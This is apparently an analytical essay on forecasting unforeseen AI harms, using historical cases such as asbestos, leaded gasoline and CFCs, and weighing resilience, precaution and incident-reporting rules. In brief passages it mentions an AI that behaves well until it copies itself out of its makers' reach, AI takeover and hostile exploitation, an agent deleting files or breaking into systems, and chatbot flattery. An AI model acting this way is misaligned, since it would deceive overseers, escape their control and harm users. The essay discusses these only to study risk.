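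AI can also cause harms that depend on how people respond to it. Flattery from a chatbot does little damage unless somebody acts on it, so a forecaster has to predict what users will do as well as what the machine will do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on what AI would be like by 2026. They judge his technical predictions eerily accurate but his social predictions mostly wrong in direction, as he has conceded. One essay proves little, but the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had the same weakness.

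It is less clear that AI causes harm through new mechanisms. Emergent misalignment is a new mechanism, but fraud, flattery and emotional dependence rely on human weaknesses that people have known about for centuries. Chatbots also don't release new substances into people's lungs or the stratosphere, which is a good reason to expect fewer surprises like the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, at least until AI helps people invent many new substances.

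### Many technologies under one name

If AI is really *k* independent technologies, each with a chance *p* of a serious surprise, the formula used earlier for the parts of a single technology also gives the chance of at least one surprise from AI:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance for each technology (p) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
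| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Not every cell is plausible, because *p* should fall as *k* rises. If we divide AI into more pieces, each piece has fewer users to harm. The 20 percent figure came from technologies as large as electrification, so it would be unreasonable to apply it to a hundred separate chatbot features. The one-in-three estimate at the start of this section counts AI as about two major technologies. That count is a guess, based on people using AI both as a source of advice and company and as a worker that writes code and carries out tasks. Someone who thinks these systems will soon run laboratories, schools and armies could reasonably choose five.

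The chances are not independent either, because many products rely on the same few models. If a model flatters people, the tutor, the companion and the medical assistant built on it will all tend to do the same. In the extreme case, where a flaw appears in every product or in none, the chance of a surprise is *p*, however many products there are.

In a less extreme example, 20 technologies each have a 5 percent chance of a surprise. If they are independent, the chance of at least one surprise is 64 percent and the chance of three or more is 8 percent. Suppose instead that they share underlying models, with an even chance that the models are sound and nothing goes wrong, and an even chance that they are flawed and each technology has a 10 percent chance of a surprise. Each technology's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one surprise falls to 44 percent and the chance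 of three or more doubles to 16 percent. Shared models therefore make it more likely both that nothing goes wrong and that several things go wrong together.

### People exposed before anyone notices

Speed doesn't make a hazard any harder to foresee, but it can turn a small surprise into a serious one. The number of people exposed before anyone detects the harm is roughly:

people exposed = new people exposed per year × years until detection

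By 1935 most American gasoline contained lead, and Herbert Needleman published his evidence of IQ loss in apparently healthy children in 1979. About 3.5 million babies were born in the United States each year in between, so around 150 million children grew up exposed to lead before there was good evidence of this harm. ChatGPT grew from zero to 800 million weekly users in the three years to October 2025, an average of about 270 million new users a year, which is fast enough to reach 150 million people in less than seven months. Someone would have to detect a hazard in chatbots almost 80 times as fast to keep the number of people exposed the same.

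| Years until detection | American children exposed to leaded gasoline | ChatGPT users exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 million | 270 million |
| 3 | 10 million | 800 million |
| 10 | 35 million | 2.7 billion |
| 44 | 150 million | Nearly everyone online |

The comparison is slightly biased against chatbots, since it counts users worldwide but only American children. ChatGPT's growth was also uneven, and it had closer to 100 million weekly users after its first year. But the formula understates the speed of updates, which need no adoption period. OpenAI rolled out its flattering version of GPT-4o within days to a service with 500 million weekly users.

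A technology can also reach many people while giving each of them only a small dose. A child in 1960 breathed lead all day, whereas many people use a chatbot for a few minutes a week. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But the same study found that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They add that where mistakes have serious consequences, as in criminal justice, institutions often still use decades-old statistical methods.

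*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads and that produced the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the boldest adopters set the pace. Its best example is a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. The group is probably right about fast harms, because one careless user can be enough to cause them. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are the better guide to slow harms, such as children learning less, because these depend more on hours of use than on how many people have tried AI.

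### A century of inventions in a decade

AI could also cause surprises indirectly, by helping people invent other things. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most detailed case that AI could drive a hundred years of technological progress in ten. They think AI systems will probably match the research effort of all human scientists within two decades. After that, they expect AI research effort to grow fivefold a year in a conservative scenario and 25-fold in an aggressive one, compared with about 4 percent a year for human research effort.

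Progress would speed up less than research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold because research also needs experiments and equipment. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would be enough. Growth of 5-fold a year would raise effort about 10 million-fold in ten years, a thousand times the required increase. (A later passage gives this conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their table.)

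The argument is weaker than this margin suggests. The extra allowance for experiments is a round number, and if some experiments can't go any faster, more thinking won't replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a century's worth of progress could come mostly from fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology. This is a fair answer about progress in general but a weaker one about surprises, because the worst unforeseen harms of the twentieth century came from physical products, and a century of new mathematics would produce few of those directly.

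If the compression did extend to physical products, surprises would come much closer together. In one thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 all happen by 1935, and only about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. At the historical rate, a century of great achievements produces roughly four serious surprises in the strict sense. Fitting that century into ten years would not shorten the time that harms such as tumours take to develop. If each harm took thirty years to appear, all four technologies would be in wide use before anyone noticed the first problem.

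MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, though they don't claim it would be worse overall than slow progress. They also say their list of challenges leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them".

The main reply is that the slow steps come after invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. Even if AI designed a drug in an afternoon, for instance, clinical trials would still take years. The three researchers also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because in their tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If new products reach the public at the usual speed, the surprises they cause will also arrive at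 the usual speed.

However, clinical trials also reveal many of a drug's harms. Kapoor and colleagues have good reasons for wanting governments to find ways to speed up drug testing, but faster testing would remove some of the protection their argument relies on. Downing and colleagues found more later safety problems in drugs that regulators had approved early on limited evidence.

### What makes AI easier to watch and correct

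No earlier technology has had so many people looking for its dangers in advance. That should make surprises in the strict sense rarer, but it does less to prevent surprises in the loose sense, because people can ignore many warnings as easily as a few. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI companions and the harms of flattery surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had feared did not happen. Specialists had warned about both companions and flattery, which moved these hazards from grade B to grade C but did not prevent them.

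Developers can also change or withdraw software far more easily than a manufacturer can recall a chemical. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and within hours the company had disabled both for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Nobody can remove asbestos from ceilings that quickly, and CFCs stay in the air for decades after factories stop making them. But a company has to know about a harm before it can act, and it can't recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. Collingridge's dilemma also applies, because a model becomes much harder to switch off once hospitals and power companies depend on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a capable model might behave well until it had copied itself out of its makers' reach.

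Companies can log almost everything their models do, whereas nobody took regular blood samples from a national sample of American children until the 1970s. An investigator who suspects a problem with a chatbot can search millions of conversations in a day. But the logs don't record what happens after the user closes the app, such as whether somebody lost a job or stopped seeing friends. Social media companies have kept detailed logs for twenty years, and researchers still disagree about whether their products harm teenagers. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with transport, where it is usually clear that a vehicle caused a crash. The cause should be similarly clear when an AI agent deletes a company's files, but it may be as hard to establish as with social media when an AI companion makes a lonely person lonelier.

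The best reason for optimism may be that AI can help find harms. Google already uses language models to test open-source software for security flaws. Similar tools could search medical records, which for years held evidence that asbestos caused mesothelioma before anyone looked for it. A system that searched for such evidence every night might catch many grade B harms while they were still small.

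AI could not shorten the latency of a disease, though, and somebody still has to ask the right question. Narayanan and Kapoor describe failures that seem obvious in hindsight but that testing missed. The developers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot evidently did not expect people to have long conversations with it, and it behaved erratically in those conversations. Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. AI could suggest such tests too, but in these two cases a few curious colleagues would have been enough to find the problems.

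### Which past cases should count?

The starting rate of one in five assumes that AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity, cars and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, think it does. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, as happened with electric motors, which took nearly forty years to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They think a normal technology can still be harmful, and they consider unpredictable social effects typical of powerful technologies, so a high rate of surprise would be consistent with their position. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) argues, by contrast, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. That is true of the models' inner workings but less clear for AI's social effects, since nobody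 in 1900 knew what electricity would do to cities either.

David Manheim compares AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that both revolutions hurt most of the people who lived through them. By his estimate, farming worsened health for about ten thousand years, and industrial towns raised death rates for much of the nineteenth century. He gives two-to-one odds that, even if AI has turned out at least moderately well by 2040, people will widely agree that it clearly did more harm than good for a time.

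Manheim acknowledges that this evidence is thin. The two revolutions gave him the idea, so they can't also test it. He got his longer list of cases from ChatGPT, then asked it whether one could plausibly argue that each had at first hurt most of the people it affected, a question he admits was leading. He also accepts that vaccines and sanitation are exceptions. One of his figures, that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, is far too high. The more basic problem for a report on surprise is that Victorians could see the slums and child labour around them. Most of the harm he describes was therefore grade D, and the strict surprise of the Industrial Revolution was global warming.

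Manheim also asks whether the right comparison is the emergence of a smarter species. The AI Futures Project takes this idea seriously, and expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of 2025 and to end up far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and that the important thing is power, which people gain from their tools, including AI. The AI Futures Project answers that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, so the scale is clear at its ends even though it is unclear in the middle.

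Even if the AI Futures Project is right about intelligence, the arrival of a smarter species is a poor source for a base rate. Many large mammals disappeared from Australia and the Americas after humans arrived, though a changing climate may also have contributed. These extinctions are a reason to worry, but they are close to a single case, and they differ from AI because people design AI systems and can test them beforehand. A takeover by AI would also not count as a strict surprise. Writers have been predicting one for a century, so it would be a grade C.

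Some researchers would give up such comparisons. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns of an "analogy trap" in which policymakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, when some advanced systems are becoming centres of power in their own right. That may be good advice for writing laws, but a forecaster who rejects every analogy has no base rate to start from and must rely on intuition.

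Ordinary major technologies are the best starting point for judging the systems on sale in 2026, because people still mostly use these systems as tools and there are twenty cases to count instead of one or two. Those cases will no longer be a good guide if new drugs, materials and machines begin to reach the public several times as fast as they did before AI. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, says that the *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth from year to year. The two forecasts should therefore begin to diverge quite soon.

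## What can be done about hazards that nobody can name?

People can limit the damage from a hazard they can't yet name by watching for unexplained harm, paying independent researchers to investigate, and keeping new products easy to withdraw. For asbestos, leaded gasoline, CFCs and social media, such measures might have produced good evidence 5 to 30 years sooner. In most of these cases, acting promptly on the evidence would have saved even more time. Neither earlier evidence nor prompt action helps much against a harm that spreads faster than people can respond, and writers on AI disagree about how seriously to take the possibility of such a harm.

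### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The two broad strategies for safety are anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, and resilience, which means being able to notice, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that resilience is usually better because most guesses about specific dangers are wrong.

Wildavsky explains in *Anticipation Versus Resilience* that to anticipate a danger successfully, a regulator must know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and must then carry out the prevention. If the regulator had an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of these five things right, it would get all five right only about a third of the time. Resilience requires less prediction but more resources. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky list wealth, knowledge,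 energy, communication and organisational capacity as resources that people can use to solve problems they did not foresee. Spare hospital beds, for example, are useful in an epidemic, a chemical leak or a train crash.

Wildavsky accepted anticipation in some cases. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, says he accepted it where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. His earlier essay *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Public Interest, 1978) accepts that people need to anticipate disasters from which they could not recover, but warns that there may be no limit to the disasters they could imagine.

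Short's best objection is that people learn little from trial and error alone. Scientists and public health agencies discovered many hazards by looking for them, often with government money. For example, Americans learned little from forty years of using leaded gasoline while the industry controlled the research.

### Resilience for AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply resilience to AI. They argue that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because it is so hard to work out the risks before people use a system. They recommend four groups of measures:

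- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building expertise in government and funding research on risks
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, including through models that anyone can download, so that no single failure affects everybody

They consider the first three groups worthwhile whatever happens with AI. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues went further, calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and saying it "must become central". Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky give some support to the claim of neglect in *Load-Bearing* (2026), where they warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can put safeguards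 in place.

### Precaution without a named harm

As the European Environment Agency defines it, the precautionary principle justifies acting on incomplete evidence after weighing the pros and cons, but it still requires some plausible evidence of a particular harm. For harms nobody has thought of, David Gee, who wrote the agency's chapter on the principle, suggests looking at properties that would make any harm hard to undo, such as how long a substance lasts and how far it spreads.

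This test would have done fairly well in the past. A chemist in 1930 could have flagged CFCs as long-lasting gases that would spread around the world, without knowing anything about ozone chemistry. The test would also have flagged lead, PFAS and asbestos fibres, which all persist. But it would have flagged glass and argon, which are mostly harmless, and missed thalidomide, which leaves the body within days. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate first than what to ban.

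For AI, the equivalent property is whether a company can withdraw a model, which it can't do once people have downloaded it. Downloadable models would therefore require more caution under the agency's test. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, want more of them, because a flaw in one dominant model could affect every product built on it. A reasonable compromise is to release a model for download only after people have used it, or one about as capable, on the company's own computers for about a year. That would reveal some harms that appear quickly but very few of those that develop slowly.

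### Kolt's black swans

The law professor Noam Kolt is concerned with "algorithmic black swans", meaning AI harms that are very large and hard to predict. He argues that governments must try to prevent them, because no compensation can make up for a catastrophe. He proposes five principles for regulation:

1. Aim to anticipate and reduce large-scale harm.
2. Use a variety of measures that are unlikely to fail together.
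3. Choose rules that still work when AI is far more widespread.
4. Keep trying out new rules and testing whether they work.
5. Give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

Kolt agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on much of the practical detail, including whistleblower protection and several regulators instead of one. They disagree mainly about the fifth principle. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a cost-benefit calculation that includes such an estimate is mostly guesswork. The principle also gives more weight to disasters that somebody has already imagined.

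Kolt's fourth principle is more useful for unknown hazards. He suggests paying members of the public to find flaws in high-risk AI systems, and secretly planting some flaws to see whether participants notice them. Suppose participants find 30 of 40 planted flaws, or 75 percent, and also 60 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 80 real flaws, of which about 20 are still undiscovered. The true number of undiscovered flaws is probably higher, because regulators can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

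### Is ignorance a reason to stop?

Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* (2026) argues that unknown dangers are a reason not to build superintelligent AI until people know how to keep it safe. Its first example is ritonavir, an HIV drug made by Abbott. In 1998 a new crystal form of the drug appeared that would not dissolve in water. Each crystal acted as a template for more, and soon two factories could no longer make the original form. In the essay's terms, the drug's ability to dissolve was a "hidden invariant", a condition that people rely on because it has always held. The essay argues that a superintelligent AI could search for many more such conditions and break them, and that people can't defend themselves against threats they can't conceive of.

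The ritonavir case partly contradicts this last claim. Nobody at Abbott had foreseen the second crystal form, but patients switched to a liquid version while the company developed a new capsule. The essay also cites an estimate that 15 to 45 percent of comparable drugs have a more stable form that nobody has found. Failures as bad as ritonavir's are rare, so most hidden weaknesses of this kind evidently do not lead to disaster.

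The argument is stronger if the AI is looking for weaknesses to exploit, because it could choose the ones from which people can't recover. But then the main danger is that the AI is hostile or out of control, a danger people have already named. A superintelligent AI under reliable control could find the same weaknesses so that people could fix them. The essay is right that trial and error is a bad way to find out which kind of AI someone has built. In reply to such proposals, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would be very hard to enforce, since many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost of building them keeps falling.

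### Testing the measures on past cases

The table gives rough judgements of how many years each measure could have saved. For research and staged release, this is how much sooner somebody could have had good evidence of harm. For liability and a ban, it is how much sooner most use could have ended.

| Case | Monitoring and independent research | Staged release with testing | Liability | Prompt ban |
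|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 15–20 | 0 | 10–20 | 30 |
| Leaded gasoline | 20–30 | 10–30 | 0 | 60 |
| CFCs | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Social media | 5–15 | 5–15 | 0–5 | Unclear |

If British inspectors had kept the death statistics that Lucy Deane wanted in 1898, they could probably have confirmed by about 1910, instead of 1930, that asbestos dust was killing workers. A staged release of asbestos would have revealed mesothelioma only if the first stage had lasted forty years. A staged release of CFCs would have shown that they were excellent refrigerants, but not that they damaged the ozone layer.

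Facebook was released in stages, to one group of colleges at a time, but nobody published a comparison of students' mental health across those groups until more than fifteen years later. People therefore learn little from a staged release unless somebody measures the right outcome at each stage.

Liability works best when victims can show who harmed them. In 1973 an American appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who had sued asbestos manufacturers, and thousands of other workers then sued. American use of asbestos fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 1,000 by the mid-2010s without a general ban, although workplace rules also contributed. According to slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate policy, the claims nearly brought down the Lloyd's insurance market. If such lawsuits had begun to succeed soon after Richard Doll published his lung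 cancer study in 1955, the decline could have started 10 to 20 years earlier. But a child could not have proved that leaded gasoline had slightly lowered their IQ, and nobody can trace a skin cancer to the CFCs from a particular spray can.

A ban could have saved the most time. Leaded gasoline was already off the market in 1925, so keeping it off would have ended most American exposure 60 years before the deep cuts of 1985–86. For asbestos, the Dutch study described earlier estimated that each year of delay led to roughly 1,200 more deaths. According to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle*, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would also have saved the Netherlands 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion).

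### Failures of knowledge and failures to act

Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of British factories, wrote in 1934 that people had badly missed "opportunities for discovery and prevention" of asbestos disease (Gee and Greenberg). Failures to discover a hazard need different remedies from failures to prevent its harm.

To find harms that nobody knows about, researchers need to look in less familiar places, which they rarely do. Grandjean reports in *Science for precautionary decision-making* that from 2000 to 2009, environmental journals published about 8,900 articles on lead, whose dangers were already well known, but only about 350 on 13 widely used chemicals that American regulators particularly wanted data on. Five of those chemicals had no articles. Moving a tenth of the lead research to the 13 chemicals would have more than tripled the work on them. Governments also spend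 far more on developing technologies than on checking them for hazards. Gee reports that over two decades the European Union spent only about 3 percent of its €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying potential hazards.

If officials have the evidence and don't act, another study may only give them a reason to wait. One remedy is to decide in advance how much evidence each kind of action requires. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested in 1965 that slight evidence should be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but that making people stop smoking should require very strong evidence.

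Gee also favours assurance bonds. A company deposits money before it starts an activity and gets it back if no harm occurs. A bond can cover hazards that nobody has named, because the company pays no matter what the harm turns out to be. But for a product like asbestos, somebody would have to hold the money for at least forty years.

Grandjean repeats the agency's view that a lack of political will seems to matter more than a lack of information. The table supports this view, but the agency's cases are a biased sample, as explained earlier. With leaded gasoline, the failure to act also caused ignorance, because officials left the research to the industry.

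### When resilience is too slow

Resilience can prevent a catastrophe only if:

time to notice + time to respond < time until the damage is too great to recover from

CFCs met this condition easily. Rich countries phased them out 22 years after the first warning. In the simulation of a world without regulation, ozone over the tropics did not collapse until the 2050s. A new virus might not meet the condition. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, it reaches 80 million, or 1 percent of humanity, in about 20 weeks. The first Covid vaccines took around 11 months to develop, so people would have to rely on measures already in place, such as stocks of masks and routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses.

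Wildavsky's strategy also assumes that failures stay separate. He thought that firms and products should be free to fail so that society could learn from them. Short points out that this works only if a backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the part it replaces. If a hospital's main system and backup both run on the same AI model, a single flaw in that model could make both fail.

### What precaution costs

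Precaution can deprive people of something useful or push them towards a substitute with dangers of its own. CFCs were themselves a safer substitute for toxic coolants. Many of their replacements, called HFCs, spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 countries agreed to phase them down too. When American refiners took lead out of gasoline, many added the compound MTBE, which later leaked into groundwater.

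Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that slower growth also causes deaths, because richer people are healthier. They quote a claim that a 15 percent pay rise does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old manufacturing worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. That is probably an exaggeration, since good health also helps people earn more, but slower growth does cause some deaths.

Suppose an AI system for diagnosing disease would save 10,000 lives a year. Delaying it by six months for more testing would lead to 5,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. The delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than a 5 percent chance of a harm that would kill 100,000 people. Short delays can therefore be worthwhile even for a very useful product, but only if the extra tests have a realistic chance of finding the harm.

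### Reporting and testing rules for AI

By late 2026, the European Union and California both required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. The EU's rules, which also require developers to test these models, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code that gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. The code also calls for independent outside testing, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find qualified testers.

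California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. They must disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to use any. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, that gives companies 72 hours to report.

These rules are best at catching sudden events that a company can trace to its own model, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers. They are much less likely to catch slow or diffuse harms. For example, if a chatbot made 100 million people slightly lonelier, there would be no single incident to report. OpenAI's flattering update probably wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident when the company withdrew it, because nobody had yet linked it to a death or serious injury. Outside testers might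 have caught the flattery, but they can find only problems that they think to test for and that appear before release.

Drug regulators have a way to learn about harms that nobody has defined. After thalidomide, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, which lets doctors report any suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. A similar scheme for AI would let psychiatrists and teachers report odd patterns before anyone had a name for them. It would work best for unusual problems. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor would rarely have thought to blame the painkiller Vioxx for one.

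To detect a small increase in a common problem, researchers have to compare people who use a product with similar people who don't. AI companies could do this by giving a new feature to a random half of their users a few months early, asking both halves about their sleep, mood and friendships, and letting outside researchers publish the results. Software companies already run such experiments to find out which version of a product people use more.
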